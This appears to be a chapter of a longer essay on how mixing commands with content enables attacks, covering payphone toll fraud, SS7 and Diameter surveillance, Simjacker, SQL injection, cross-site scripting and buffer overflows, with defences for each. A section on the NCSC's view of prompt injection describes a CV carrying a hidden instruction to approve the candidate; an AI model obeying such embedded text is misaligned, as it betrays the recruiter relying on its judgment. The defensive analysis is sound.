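In *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*, Bichler and Clarke describe a market in these codes. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, hustlers at the Manhattan terminal sold international calls for a fraction of the normal price. They charged some calls to calling-card numbers that they had picked up by watching travellers dial or had bought from middlemen in touch with hackers. They routed others through company switchboards (private branch exchanges, or PBXs), using codes that hackers had obtained by breaking in. Because the numbers and codes were valid, the hustlers did not need to imitate a switching office.

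The police made little progress, because evidence was hard to gather and the people they arrested were often back the next day. At the end of 1990 the terminal's managers blocked direct international dialling from its payphones. The hustlers left, but soon returned when they discovered they could reach international lines through long-distance carriers' access codes, which federal competition rules barred the terminal from blocking. The managers then removed 90 of the 347 phones, but the trade continued. Gates worked much better. Staff used them to close off 110 of the worst phones outside rush hours, and payphone revenue dropped steeply.

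The gates were ugly, needed staff to move them every day and breached the terminal's contracts with phone companies. John Gammino, a telecommunications consultant, studied records from programmable payphones to find a replacement. Many calls went to businesses that were closed at the time, and the businesses confirmed that strangers were calling abroad through their PBXs. Gammino's software blocked international calls and switched off the payphone's keypad once a call connected to a business number on a list. A hustler could still reach the PBX but not key in the code.

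The managers tried the software on 24 phones in March 1992. Bichler and Clarke compare 12 days before the change with 12 days after it. Calls longer than ten minutes fell from 713 to 388, and calls longer than a hundred minutes fell from 92 to 48. By June every payphone in the terminal had the software, and the trade disappeared.

The trial had no comparison group, and the terminal was also removing phones and fighting other crime, so the fall in revenue can't be attributed to the software alone. The long-run result is more convincing. Between July 1994 and March 1995, nobody made an international call from the 24 test phones. Revenue did not rise at the Port Authority's other sites, which suggests the hustlers hadn't moved there. For the rest of Manhattan, the evidence is mostly a decline in newspaper stories, which could just mean reporters had lost interest.

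Switching off the keypad closed an in-band channel on the calls where that channel had become dangerous. This was a minor inconvenience for honest callers, who had to use coins to reach voicemail and pagers at the listed numbers, and few complained.

Getting the phone company to install the software everywhere was harder than writing it. The company objected to the $350,000 cost and argued that the crime would only move elsewhere. It also had little to lose from the fraud, since providers generally passed the losses on to customers, and AT&T's contracts held a PBX's owner responsible for any breach. The Port Authority's success against the fraud reduced its own income. Its net payphone profits fell from about $2.6 million in 1990 to about $750,000 in 1994. Bichler and Clarke think its managers acted out of pride, because they were ashamed of the terminal's reputation.

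PBX fraud continued after the hustlers were gone. Francillon's slides describe criminals who use hacked PBXs to call premium-rate numbers and take a share of the charges. They also cover SIM boxes, which hold up to 64 SIM cards and can disguise international calls as domestic ones. An industry survey cited in the slides estimated operators' fraud losses at $38.1 billion in 2015. That estimate covers far more kinds of fraud than Bell's figures did, so the two aren't comparable, but separate signalling clearly did not make telephone fraud rare.

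### Telephony under the yardstick

The relevant channel is the one that blue boxes used, in which sounds on a voice circuit could control calls between exchanges. Text messages that carry commands to SIM cards are a different channel.

Converted trunks meet the first condition, that the receiver no longer acts on instructions in content, because they have no detector for a caller's 2,600 Hz tone. An exchange still acts on keypad tones when a subscriber dials, but the subscriber is entitled to give that instruction.

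The second condition, that this holds for nearly all equipment in use, is met in the United States but is harder to establish elsewhere. The FCC reported in October 2025 that 74.5% of residential and 80.2% of business wireline voice service was internet-based by June 2024. Internet calling keeps signalling separate from speech, and SS7 does the same for many of the remaining older lines. Nikkel writes in *History of Hacking* that most public networks worldwide have stopped using in-band signalling and that phreaking is now only of historical interest. That is probably right, but Nikkel gives no count, and R2 and MITRE's unnamed countries leave some doubt.

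The third condition concerns compatibility, which causes the most trouble. Sherr and colleagues found that some newer equipment with separate channels for signals and speech still honoured an in-band tone, perhaps to stay compatible with older equipment. Emergency networks openly use tones for compatibility. NENA's *LPG (Legacy PSAP Gateway)* (2017), from the American emergency-number association, describes a gateway that lets an old answering point work with a new network, using an internet connection on one side and a multifrequency interface on the other.

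In the United States, the channel the blue box used counts as retired from June 2006 at the latest. Emergency trunks still use multifrequency signalling, but their tones don't let a caller route a call or avoid paying for one. Worldwide, the channel is probably close to retired, but confirming this would take a count of circuits that nobody seems to have made.

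## Attacks on the separate signalling network

CCIS put call control on a network that callers couldn't reach. SS7, the international standard that followed it, kept this separation and the assumption that anyone who can send a signalling message is a legitimate telephone company. People who attack SS7 get access to the signalling network and send it ordinary messages, so they don't need to imitate a 2,600 Hz tone.

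### What SS7 does for a mobile phone

Telephone companies first used SS7 for calls between fixed phones. Standards bodies later extended it to mobile phones, which other networks need to locate as they move. Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the British telecommunications regulator, explains that 2G and 3G networks use SS7 to authenticate handsets, set up calls, deliver text messages and support roaming, which lets a phone work on another company's network.

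Suppose a British subscriber lands in Kenya, and a friend at home sends a text.

1. The phone contacts a Kenyan network, which gets the data it needs to authenticate the phone from the subscriber's home operator.
2. The home operator records in its subscriber database that the Kenyan network now serves the phone.
3. The friend's operator queries that database to find out where to send the text.
4. It sends the text over SS7 to the Kenyan network, which delivers it.

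In the first two steps, the home operator has to believe the Kenyan network. An attacker who falsely reports that a phone has joined a new network may be able to have the phone's calls and texts sent there. In the third step, the home operator has to answer the query, or the text won't arrive. An attacker can use queries of this kind to find out which network is serving a phone and which mast is nearest.

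Each SS7 message carries its sender's address, called a global title, which looks like a mobile number but identifies a piece of network equipment. SS7 has no authentication, so the receiving network can't verify this address. EFF, an American digital-rights group, traces the lack of authentication to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when monopolies controlled most of the industry and trusted one another, and few systems used modern encryption. The standards bodies that added mobile services in the 1990s and 2000s still did not make security a priority.

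### How outsiders gained access

Competition and roaming brought many more companies onto the network. *Finding You* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reports more than 750 mobile networks on the IP Exchange, the private backbone that carries signalling between operators. The exchange's rules allow only mobile operators to connect.

But other businesses have legitimate reasons to want access. Some sell mobile service over another company's masts, some send appointment reminders and bank codes in bulk, and some connect vehicles or meters. Operators leased global titles to these businesses. According to Citizen Lab, a lease has typically cost between $5,000 and $15,000 a month, and the customer could sublet the address. A network that receives a message from a leased address can identify only the operator that owns the address. Ofcom points out that some customers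 don't route their messages through the owner's network, so the owner can't monitor those messages.

An attacker may not need a lease. Businesses can pay lookup services by the query to find out whether a number is active and which network is serving it.

*When You Roam, You're Not Alone* (Deibert and Miller, 2023) describes a small group of telephone companies, some of which sold surveillance firms access to the signalling network. Governments can also gain access through operators they control. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security ultimately owns the operator Gmobile. Between November 2022 and June 2023, five Gmobile addresses sent messages intended to locate phones in African countries.

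Operators had little incentive to stop leasing, since it brought in revenue and much of the harm fell on other companies' subscribers. In March 2023 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, advised against the practice altogether but could not force anyone to comply.

### From demonstrations to bank thefts

In 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, that someone with SS7 access could find a phone's approximate location from its number. At the 2014 congress he showed how much surveillance was possible with basic software and an SS7 connection. German researchers also showed that year that outsiders could listen to calls and read texts.

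By 2017 criminals were using the weakness to steal money. Many banks confirm a transfer by texting the customer a code, on the assumption that only the customer's phone will receive it. *Abusing Data in the Middle*, by the mobile-security company iVerify, describes a 2017 incident in which attackers intercepted these codes over SS7 and took money from several German bank accounts. Daily Security Review's *SS7 Alarm* mentions a similar attack at Metro Bank in Britain in 2019.

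Location tracking is much more common. Deibert and Miller counted over 13 million surveillance attempts against African countries in 2023, from more than 375 networks. They also cite an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which found that a European surveillance company's system had tried to locate a Mexican journalist's phone the day before the journalist was murdered. This doesn't show that the attempt worked or that the killers had the location.

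American officials mostly responded with recommendations. In 2017 an FCC advisory committee recommended firewalls, monitoring and filtering for SS7, and in 2018 it gave similar advice for Diameter, the protocol that 4G networks use. The large carriers said they had followed the advice, and in 2020 the FCC welcomed their progress. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024) opened a new inquiry that March, a month after Senator Ron Wyden called for minimum security requirements. This time the agency asked specifically whether anyone had succeeded in tracking locations since 2018, and whether they had used leased American addresses.

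AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile replied that their firewalls were working and that they needed no audits, according to EFF. Kevin Briggs, a telecommunications specialist at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, disagreed. He had seen reports of someone tracking one person in the United States in March 2022 and three more subscribers the following month. He also said he knew of other incidents, including some in which attackers monitored the content of messages. The carriers saw no need to report their success rates to the government, although those figures would have been the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

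Officials may also have underestimated how precise the tracking could be. The FCC's advisers wrote in 2018 that SS7 and Diameter could reveal a phone's cell or general area but not its GPS coordinates. Citizen Lab later published a captured reply that contained a latitude and longitude.

Britain went further than the United States. The regulator, Ofcom, found that addresses made from +44 numbers were among the most significant and persistent sources of malicious signalling in the world. In April 2025 it banned new leases immediately and gave existing ones a year to end, with exceptions for two technical cases until 22 October 2026. The ban can't stop attackers from leasing other countries' numbers. Ofcom also says in its *Guidance for number range holders to prevent misuse of Global Titles* that malicious messages had come from +44 addresses that operators had not leased out.

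### The two campaigns in *Bad Connection*

In late 2024 Citizen Lab began investigating unusual entries in the logs of a signalling firewall, a filter between one operator's network and the rest. Cellusys, which makes the firewall, shared its data, and three other telecommunications companies helped. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026) compared the logs with internet routing records, regulators' lists of numbers and the routes that operators declare to one another. The comparison helped identify where messages had entered the signalling network, which can't be determined reliably from a sender's address.

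They found two long-running campaigns and distinguished them by their technical patterns. For example, SS7 queries that supposedly came from unrelated operators had nearly consecutive serial numbers, which suggests that one system generated them.

The first campaign was detected on 25 November 2024, when an attacker spent about four hours trying to locate a well-known company executive, a customer of a Middle Eastern operator. The attacker first tried twice to get the identity number of the executive's SIM card, and the firewall blocked both attempts. Within about three minutes, location queries arrived from the addresses of seven operators in countries as far apart as Cambodia and Liechtenstein. When these failed, the attacker sent 25 queries over Diameter, then returned to SS7, and after a two-hour pause tried Diameter again.

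In all, the attacker used eleven operators' identities. One message named a Thai operator's equipment but a Chinese operator's network as its source. Syniverse, a company that relays signalling between operators, passed it on despite the contradiction. Miller and Lange linked the same campaign to more than 500 attempts since November 2022 to track phones in Thailand, South Africa, Norway and many other countries.

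The second campaign was much larger, with over 15,700 tracking attempts since October 2022. One of its SS7 addresses belonged to Telenabler, a Swedish company that had advertised leasing on its website. Citizen Lab had identified this address as a frequent source of tracking in its 2023 report, but the address stayed in use and produced more than 1,700 further attacks between October 2023 and April 2025.

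These totals count attempts rather than successes, so the study can't show how many phones the attackers located. The totals come from firewall records, which provide little information about networks without a firewall, where an attack would be more likely to work. The true number of attempts is therefore probably higher.

Miller and Lange do not attribute either campaign to a particular organisation or government. An operator whose address appears in an attack may have taken part, leased the address to someone or suffered a break-in. It may also have had no involvement, because attackers can forge addresses. Miller and Lange think the variety of targets and the years of activity suggest that commercial surveillance companies ran the systems for government clients. In an interview for The Record's *Surveillance companies exploiting telecom system to spy on targets’ locations, research shows*,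 Miller said the traffic's routing led back to Israel.

CyberScoop's *Surveillance campaigns use commercial surveillance tools to exploit long-known telecom vulnerabilities* quotes two of the operators disputing or playing down their part. The Israeli operator 019 Mobile, whose identifiers appeared in the first campaign, did not recognise the equipment names as its own. Sure, which owns the Jersey network that carried the second campaign's Diameter messages, said it does not knowingly lease access to organisations that track people.

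The second campaign left a stronger lead. Its attacks often fell on the same days as attacks from addresses belonging to Fink Telecom Services, a Swiss company that journalists had linked to phone surveillance, and both sets of attacks used similar equipment names. Miller and Lange consider the links clear, but they can't rule out that someone forged the company's identifiers.

### Commands hidden in text messages

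On 11 February 2025, after an SS7 location query, the attacker in the second campaign tried another way to find the phone by sending it a text message containing commands for its SIM card.

A SIM card is a small computer with its own programs, and mobile operators sometimes use texts to change its settings. These texts have a special header. A phone that receives one passes it to the SIM without displaying it. Some SIMs contain a program called the S@T browser, which runs the commands in such a text without authenticating the sender. The attacker's text contained commands to:

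1. obtain the identity of the network cell that the phone was using;
2. put this into a new text message;
3. send the new message, without alerting the user, to an address in Liechtenstein that the attacker probably controlled.

The result would have located the phone to within about a kilometre in a city, or up to a hundred kilometres in the countryside. The firewall blocked the text, so the SIM never ran the commands. Miller and Lange identified the attack as a version of Simjacker, which the security company Enea had made public in 2019.

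This was another case of in-band signalling, because text messages carry people's content but a text with the right header can also carry commands to the SIM. Content was already mixed into the signalling network, since SS7 carries people's texts alongside its control messages. The attacker's commands therefore travelled inside a text, which travelled over the signalling network.

Moving SIM commands to another channel would be one remedy, and requiring them to be signed would be another. The message format has room for a cryptographic signature, which the attacker's text did not include. If the S@T browser had required a valid signature from the subscriber's operator, a forged command could have reached the SIM but would have had no effect.

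### Why Diameter did not solve the problem

Diameter took over from SS7 in 4G networks and still carries the signalling for most 5G roaming. It supports encryption and authentication between operators, which SS7 lacks. But Miller and Lange found that operators largely leave these protections unused and still trust one another's messages much as they did with SS7. Operators also seldom check that a partner's messages match the network details the partner filed with the GSMA.

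An operator would struggle to fix this alone because authentication, like CCIS, requires changes at both ends. If the operator rejected every unauthenticated message, its customers would lose service when they roamed on networks that hadn't turned authentication on.

Even with encrypted links, a receiving operator often couldn't confirm that a message came from the operator named as its source. Messages between operators usually pass through relay companies, and a secure link to a relay proves only that the relay delivered the message.

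Attackers can also bypass Diameter. Many phones register with 3G and 4G networks at the same time so that they can fall back on 3G where 4G coverage runs out. Attackers who fail with one protocol can therefore try the other on the same phone, as those in the first campaign did. British operators have said they will stop offering 2G and 3G by 2033, but Ofcom expects them to keep their SS7 connections after that because their customers will still visit countries that use the older networks.

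### Signalling firewalls and 5G's protections

A signalling firewall can easily block types of message that foreign networks have no reason to send, but other types are harder to judge. A location query about a roaming phone is normal if it comes from the phone's home operator, but suspicious if it comes from anyone else. Ofcom says firewalls can't offer complete protection, partly because some attacks use the same types of message as legitimate services. Firewalls may also trust messages from inside the operator's own network, which leaves subscribers exposed to anyone who has gained access to it.

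Attackers also adapt to the filters. Hackread's *Researchers Link New SS7 Encoding Attack to Surveillance Vendor Activity* describes a surveillance company that began disguising location requests in late 2024 by changing how it encoded them.

Many operators have no signalling firewall. Citizen Lab says operators began deploying firewalls only after the GSMA finalised its SS7 security guidelines in 2017, partly because some didn't want to disrupt their leasing business. At the end of 2021, the research firm Mobilesquared estimated that a quarter of mobile operators worldwide had one. In a survey by Enea, which sells signalling firewalls, half of the operators that replied had one. Operators that answer a security company's survey may be more interested in security than most, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that adoption had grown.

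The 5G standards provide better protection through a gateway called a Security Edge Protection Proxy, which each operator can place at the border of its network. The gateway encrypts messages to other operators, protects them from alteration and authenticates the networks at each end, but only if both operators have one.

In 2023, security vendors told Citizen Lab that only a handful of operators had deployed the gateway, and not all of those were using it. By April of that year, 351 operators had launched 5G services, but 310 of them still used a design that depends on 4G equipment and lets them bypass the gateway. These figures are more than three years old, but Miller and Lange found in April 2026 that most 5G roaming relied on Diameter, which suggests that the gateway was far from universal.

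### What separation achieved

Separation still made attacks harder. A blue box needed only simple electronics, but an ordinary caller can't send an SS7 message by making a noise. An attacker now needs a lease, a cooperative company, a government's help or a way to break into an operator. Miller and Lange think only a relatively small number of well-resourced groups can run large-scale signalling attacks.

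But a few thousand dollars a month is unlikely to deter a government, or thieves who can empty bank accounts. Once they have access, they can target phones in many countries without going near them. Blue boxes mainly cost the telephone company money, whereas SS7 attacks can expose the movements and messages of ordinary phone users.

The signalling network became more valuable to attackers because mobile service required it to keep track of people's phones and deliver their texts, not because it was separated from the voice channel. If callers could still control it with sounds, far more people would be able to abuse it.

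### Where commands travel and who may send them

Separating commands from content controls where commands travel, but a system also needs authentication to control who may send them. It can have either protection without the other. SS7 keeps commands away from callers but can't verify their source, while a SIM that required signatures could safely accept commands through a channel that also carries other people's messages. An AI agent could have the same problem as SS7 if its software kept instructions separate but gave a stranger's text the wrong provenance label (a record of where a piece of data came from).

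Authentication would expose many of the forged identities described in *Bad Connection*, but it would not by itself stop someone from using a leased address, because the address is real and its owner has agreed to its use. It also would not stop a genuine operator from misusing its position. Between October and December 2019, three Saudi operators sent one American network almost 8 million requests for the locations of roughly 47,500 of their own customers' phones. On one day that Citizen Lab examined, the requests came about every 11 minutes for each phone. The American network let them through because a home operator is normally entitled to ask about its roaming customers. Preventing this would require limits on what a home operator may ask and how often.

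Attackers can also take over equipment that other networks have good reason to trust. *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group that Enea has tracked since early 2025 and calls SilentAir. The group sent SS7 and Diameter messages from hijacked equipment at operators in at least six Asian countries, mainly targeting subscribers in Taiwan. Interception made up about 18% of its activity, compared with 2% for the surveillance companies behind most signalling attacks. Some targets received login codes moments after the interception began, which Enea took as a sign that the group wanted to break into their other accounts. Enea is highly confident that SilentAir operated at the level of a state, but has low confidence in a link to China. If the hijacked equipment had held its operator's authentication keys, the group could probably have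 used those too.

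## Database queries and web pages

The Bell System needed a second network to keep callers' sounds away from call control. A program that queries a database can get similar protection over its existing connection by sending the command first and the user's text afterwards. This works well and adds little overhead. But databases still accept commands with users' text pasted into them, so the protection depends on programmers choosing the safe method every time.

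### A restaurant called Fred's Pizza

Many databases take commands in SQL, a language with a strict grammar. Suppose a website lets visitors type in a restaurant's name to find its street. To look up a restaurant called Zur Post, an example that CERT.at uses, the website's program sends the database this command:

`select street from restaurants where name = 'Zur Post'`

In SQL, single quotation marks show where a piece of text begins and ends. If the program simply pastes in whatever the visitor typed, a search for Fred's Pizza produces:

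`select street from restaurants where name = 'Fred's Pizza'`

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, treats the apostrophe as a closing quotation mark. It reads the name as "Fred" and the rest as more SQL. The rest isn't valid, so the database returns an error and an honest visitor can't find the restaurant.

A dishonest visitor could put valid SQL after the apostrophe. A condition that is true of every row would return the whole table, and some systems would accept a second command that changes or deletes records. In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's text becomes part of the command, and nothing in the finished command shows which part the visitor wrote.

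### Sending the command before the value

A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, avoids this by keeping the visitor's text out of the command:

1. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name should go: `select street from restaurants where name = ?`
2. The program sends this to the database. The parser works out that it must find rows whose name equals a single value, and return the street.
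3. The program sends "Fred's Pizza" separately, as the value.
4. The database compares the value with the names in the table. It doesn't parse the value, so the apostrophe is just a character in a name.

By the third step, the database has already fixed which operations it will run, so the value cannot add a condition or a second command. StruQ adapted this idea for language models.

An older remedy is escaping, in which the program marks each apostrophe as an ordinary character before pasting the text in. In SQL this usually means doubling it, as in `'Fred''s Pizza'`. Escaping works if the programmer does it correctly, but the value is still part of the text that the parser reads. The program and the parser must therefore interpret every special character the same way, and they may not if they use different character encodings. Escaping apostrophes also doesn't protect numbers, which SQL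 writes without quotation marks. In the condition `age > 18`, which CERT.at gives as an example of a simple query, an attacker who controls the number can add to the command without typing an apostrophe.

A programmer can forget to use a parameterised query, just as they can forget to escape a value. But a missing parameterised query is easier to find, because a reviewer or an automatic tool can look for commands that include pasted text. To check escaping, the reviewer or tool has to work out whether each pasted value went through the right escaping routine for its place in the command.

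Parameterised queries have limits too. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, because the parser needs those names to work out the query's structure. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program should match their choice against a fixed list. Some database libraries imitate parameterised queries by escaping the value and pasting it into the query text. This is safer than leaving the escaping to each programmer, but it relies on the library doing it correctly.

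### Why the flaw became less common

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a short history of SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. A decade of break-ins and leaks then led to better methods and safer defaults.

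The defaults probably mattered most, since parameterised queries were available well before the peak. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a penetration tester at the security company NVISO, notes that programmers now build almost no applications entirely from scratch. They often use frameworks, ready-made foundations for software, to store data and display pages, and many now write little SQL of their own. A framework that builds parameterised queries by default protects even programmers who have never thought about SQL injection.

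David C concludes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". The public rankings of software flaws seem to contradict this.

### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of software flaw using CVE records, the entries in the main public catalogue of these flaws. Cross-site scripting, in which a website sends an attacker's text to visitors' browsers as working code, came first. SQL injection came second, up from third the year before.

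Helme's *XSS ranked #1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA* gives the number of records behind each rank. Helme's company sells a service for one defence against cross-site scripting, but the counts come from MITRE's data. The table adds MITRE's figures for flaws that attackers are known to have used. It also includes operating-system command injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

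| Type of flaw | Records | Rank among reported flaws | Known to be exploited | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 7,303 | 1st | 7 | 10th |
| SQL injection | 3,758 | 2nd | 4 | Outside the top ten |
| Operating-system command injection | 748 | 9th | 20 | 1st |

Attackers are known to have used about one in 940 of the reported SQL injection flaws, compared with one in 37 of the command injection flaws. One possible reason is that command injection lets an attacker run programs on the machine immediately. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests other reasons, including that scanning tools easily find some kinds of flaw, which would raise the number of reports. It also warns that some attacks are hard to detect, so the counts of exploited flaws are probably incomplete.

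Programmers also know how to avoid command injection, the most exploited type of flaw in the table. CERT.at recommends that a program call another program directly and pass its arguments as a list, so that no shell interprets them.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) counts almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before, and over 3,000 more for cross-site scripting. It attributes part of the increase to growth in the catalogue as a whole and to differences in how organisations classify flaws. Reports can also increase because more people are looking for flaws.

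### Counting records and counting software

None of these counts measures how much software has the flaw. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula for the ranking:

score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of records for a type of flaw, and severity is their average rating for potential harm. MITRE rescales both to run from 0 to 1. The calculation doesn't include how many programs lack the flaw or how many people use the programs that have it. If the number of websites doubled and the proportion with SQL injection fell by a third, the number of flawed sites would still rise.

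Much of the growth comes from small add-ons. The Stack reports 48,185 CVE records published in 2025, more than 8,000 of them for cross-site scripting. Patchstack, a company that specialises in plugins for the website-building system WordPress, issued 7,007 of the year's records. The researcher Patrick Garrity told The Stack that the cross-site scripting records came mostly from WordPress plugins and older flaws.

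GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29,024 SQL injection flaws in 2026, including some in software that hardly anyone is likely to depend on. One is in version 1.0 of an "Online Shoe Store" from a site called code-projects, and it counts as much towards the total as a flaw in a bank's website would.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) comes closer to measuring the share of software affected. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, collected test results for over 2.8 million applications. It counted an application once for each type of flaw, whether the testers found four examples or 4,000. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact, and cross-site scripting as high in frequency and low in impact.

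In the same list, injection as a whole fell from third place to fifth because two other categories, misconfiguration and software supply chain failures, moved past it. Injection kept its place relative to the other categories around it, so the fall doesn't show that it became less common.

Veracode, which sells security testing, has data over a longer period. Its *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) compares automatic code scans of 1,591 applications in its first edition with scans of 457,000 in its fifteenth. The share of applications with a high-severity flaw fell from 34% to 16%. But this combines every kind of serious flaw, and the fall may reflect changes in Veracode's customers as much as changes in their code. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), however, found that the share of applications with at least one flaw from OWASP's top ten rose from 48% to 50% in a year,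 though with a wider set of tests.

David C is therefore probably right that a typical website no longer has SQL injection, although programmers and researchers still report thousands of new cases a year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more concerned about the remaining cases. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, describes the agency's August 2026 review of two years of flaws. CISA found that most break-ins came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws, and it listed injection among the recurring errors. It blamed organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design, since the technical solutions are well known.

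### Cross-site scripting

A name that enters a database safely can still cause harm when a website displays it, because browsers interpret text by different rules than databases do. Web pages are written in HTML, which puts formatting instructions between angle brackets. Suppose a site's results page repeats the visitor's search, and someone searches for `<b>pizza</b>`. If the site copies this into the page unchanged, the browser follows the instruction and displays "pizza" in bold.

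HTML can contain scripts, which are programs that the browser runs. An attacker can put a script in a comment that other people will read, or in a link that runs a search when someone clicks it. The script then runs in the victim's browser with the site's permissions. If the victim has logged in, the script may be able to read their data or act through their account.

The basic defence is output encoding, which replaces each special character with a code that the browser displays as that character. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`. Output encoding has some of the weaknesses of other forms of escaping, because the right encoding depends on whether the text goes into a paragraph, a link or a script. Automating the encoding improved this defence. CERT.at says modern web frameworks encode text correctly unless the programmer explicitly asks for active content.

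Two further defences work in the browser:

- **Content security policies.** The site sends the browser rules about which scripts may run. One common rule requires every script to carry a random value that the site changes each time it sends the page. An attacker who gets a script into the page can't predict the value, so the browser refuses to run the script.
- **Trusted Types.** Some browser functions turn a piece of text into working HTML. When a site switches this feature on, those functions reject ordinary text and accept only objects that approved parts of the site's code have made. Reviewers can then concentrate on the approved code instead of searching the whole program.

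Narisetty and colleagues credit encoding and content security policies with containing cross-site scripting, a fair description since the flaw has been limited but not eliminated. Helme's table shows it among the top four in every ranking since 2010 for which MITRE has data. These rankings combine sites that enforce the defences with sites that don't, so they can't show how well enforcement works, but they do show that many programmers still omit the defences. AI tools can make the same mistake. In tests Veracode published in 2025, AI-generated code failed on cross-site scripting 86% of the time, although those tests predate today's models.

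### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

David C wrote the NCSC post because many web security specialists assumed that prompt injection was a new form of SQL injection. The post describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. This looks much like a name that a database runs as SQL.

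David C thinks the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. In SQL, an instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses. A parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers use filters, training and markers around untrusted text to try to add one. David C therefore thinks they may never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

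The post recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using powers they don't have themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only limit the harm a model does. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do the job without a model.

The conclusion is sound for current agents, but "next token" isn't the best reason for it. A database described at that level would also seem unable to separate values from commands, since a pasted command reaches it as a single string of characters. Databases can separate them because SQL has a formal grammar and the parser always follows it.

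That grammar marks where a value ends and determines what the database will do with it. Agents already have something close to the first function, since role tags can mark exactly where a web page begins and ends in the token stream, as long as the software prevents the page's text from producing tags of its own. But no rule forces the model to treat everything between the tags as information rather than instructions.

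Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A person who reads an order inside quotation marks decides from context whether to carry it out. CERT.at adds that software can recognise code in a formal language fairly easily, but almost any English text could be an instruction to a model.

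A grammar alone isn't enough, though. SQL had one throughout the years when injection was spreading, but programmers bypassed it by pasting text into the command before it was parsed. Preventing injection required both a grammar and an interface that kept values away from the parser.

Even if a perfect boundary stopped the model from following instructions in a CV, the model would still have to interpret the CV, so a candidate could get a high score by lying.

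David C expects a wave of break-ins like the one around 2010 if developers add models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. The comparison may understate the risk to agents, because web programmers already had a working remedy when SQL injection peaked, and the flaw still took about a decade to become rare.

### Databases and web pages under the yardstick

A parameterised query meets the first condition for retiring a channel because the database no longer acts on instructions in the value. A web page that encodes its text correctly also meets this condition.

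The second condition is that nearly all software in use does this. Software may be close to meeting that condition for SQL injection, but nobody has published a count that would show whether it is, and thousands of new reports a year are a reason for doubt. It is further from meeting the condition for cross-site scripting, since OWASP still finds that flaw often.

Database queries and web pages both fail the third condition, which rules out features that bring the old channel back. Once a telephone trunk was converted, no mistake by the company's staff could make it respond to a caller's tone. A database, however, has to accept complete commands as text because programs send them that way, so it will run an injected command whenever a programmer pastes a value containing one into the query text. Database frameworks usually allow raw SQL for queries they can't build, and web frameworks let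 programmers turn encoding off to display formatted text.

A software company can close these gaps in its own code, for example by setting its tools to reject any program that pastes text into a command. CISA wants software makers to eliminate common types of flaw in this way and to publish plans for eliminating the rest.

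## Program memory and office documents

An ordinary computer keeps programs and the data they work on in the same memory, both as patterns of bits. CERT.at explains that memory only stores and returns these patterns, and that their meaning depends on how the processor uses them. If an attacker can direct the processor to data, the processor runs that data as code.

### How data becomes code

Programs consist of functions that call one another. When one function calls another, the processor saves a return address, the place where it should resume afterwards. It saves this on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the called function's data. A buffer overflow exploits this arrangement:

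1. A function reserves 64 bytes on the stack for a name that will arrive over the network.
2. It copies the name there without checking the length.
3. The attacker has sent a longer name, and the excess overwrites the return address with the location of the name itself.
4. When the function finishes, the processor goes to that location and runs the attacker's bytes as machine code.

The attacker's code now has all the program's permissions. The programmer's mistake was to leave out the length check, but the mistake was so dangerous because data and code shared the same memory. The return address, a control signal, was also stored among the data. Non-executable memory stopped data from running as code but left the return address where it was.

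### Marking memory as non-executable

An operating system divides memory into small blocks called pages and keeps a table with an entry for each. On processors with a no-execute bit, one bit of each entry controls whether the page's contents can run as code. The processor checks this bit whenever it fetches an instruction. If the page is for data only, the processor raises an error and the operating system normally ends the program. In the example above, the attack fails at the fourth step. Programs can still read, copy or display everything on a data-only page.

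The idea of keeping a processor from running data as instructions was old by the time it reached ordinary computers. The Burroughs 5000, introduced in 1961, did this with tags. From the 80286 onwards, Intel's mainstream processors could restrict execution, but only for large segments of memory. Almost all later operating systems treated memory as a single flat range, so they couldn't use the feature.

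Operating systems adopted the protection quickly once processors could mark individual pages of memory as non-executable. AMD introduced the no-execute bit with its 64-bit processors in 2003, and Intel added an equivalent to later versions of the Pentium 4. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had shipped a version of the protection in May 2003. Linux and Windows XP gained support for the bit in August 2004, although Windows at first protected only its own critical services by default. Apple's Intel-based Macs had the protection from the start, and Android made it the default in version 2.3.

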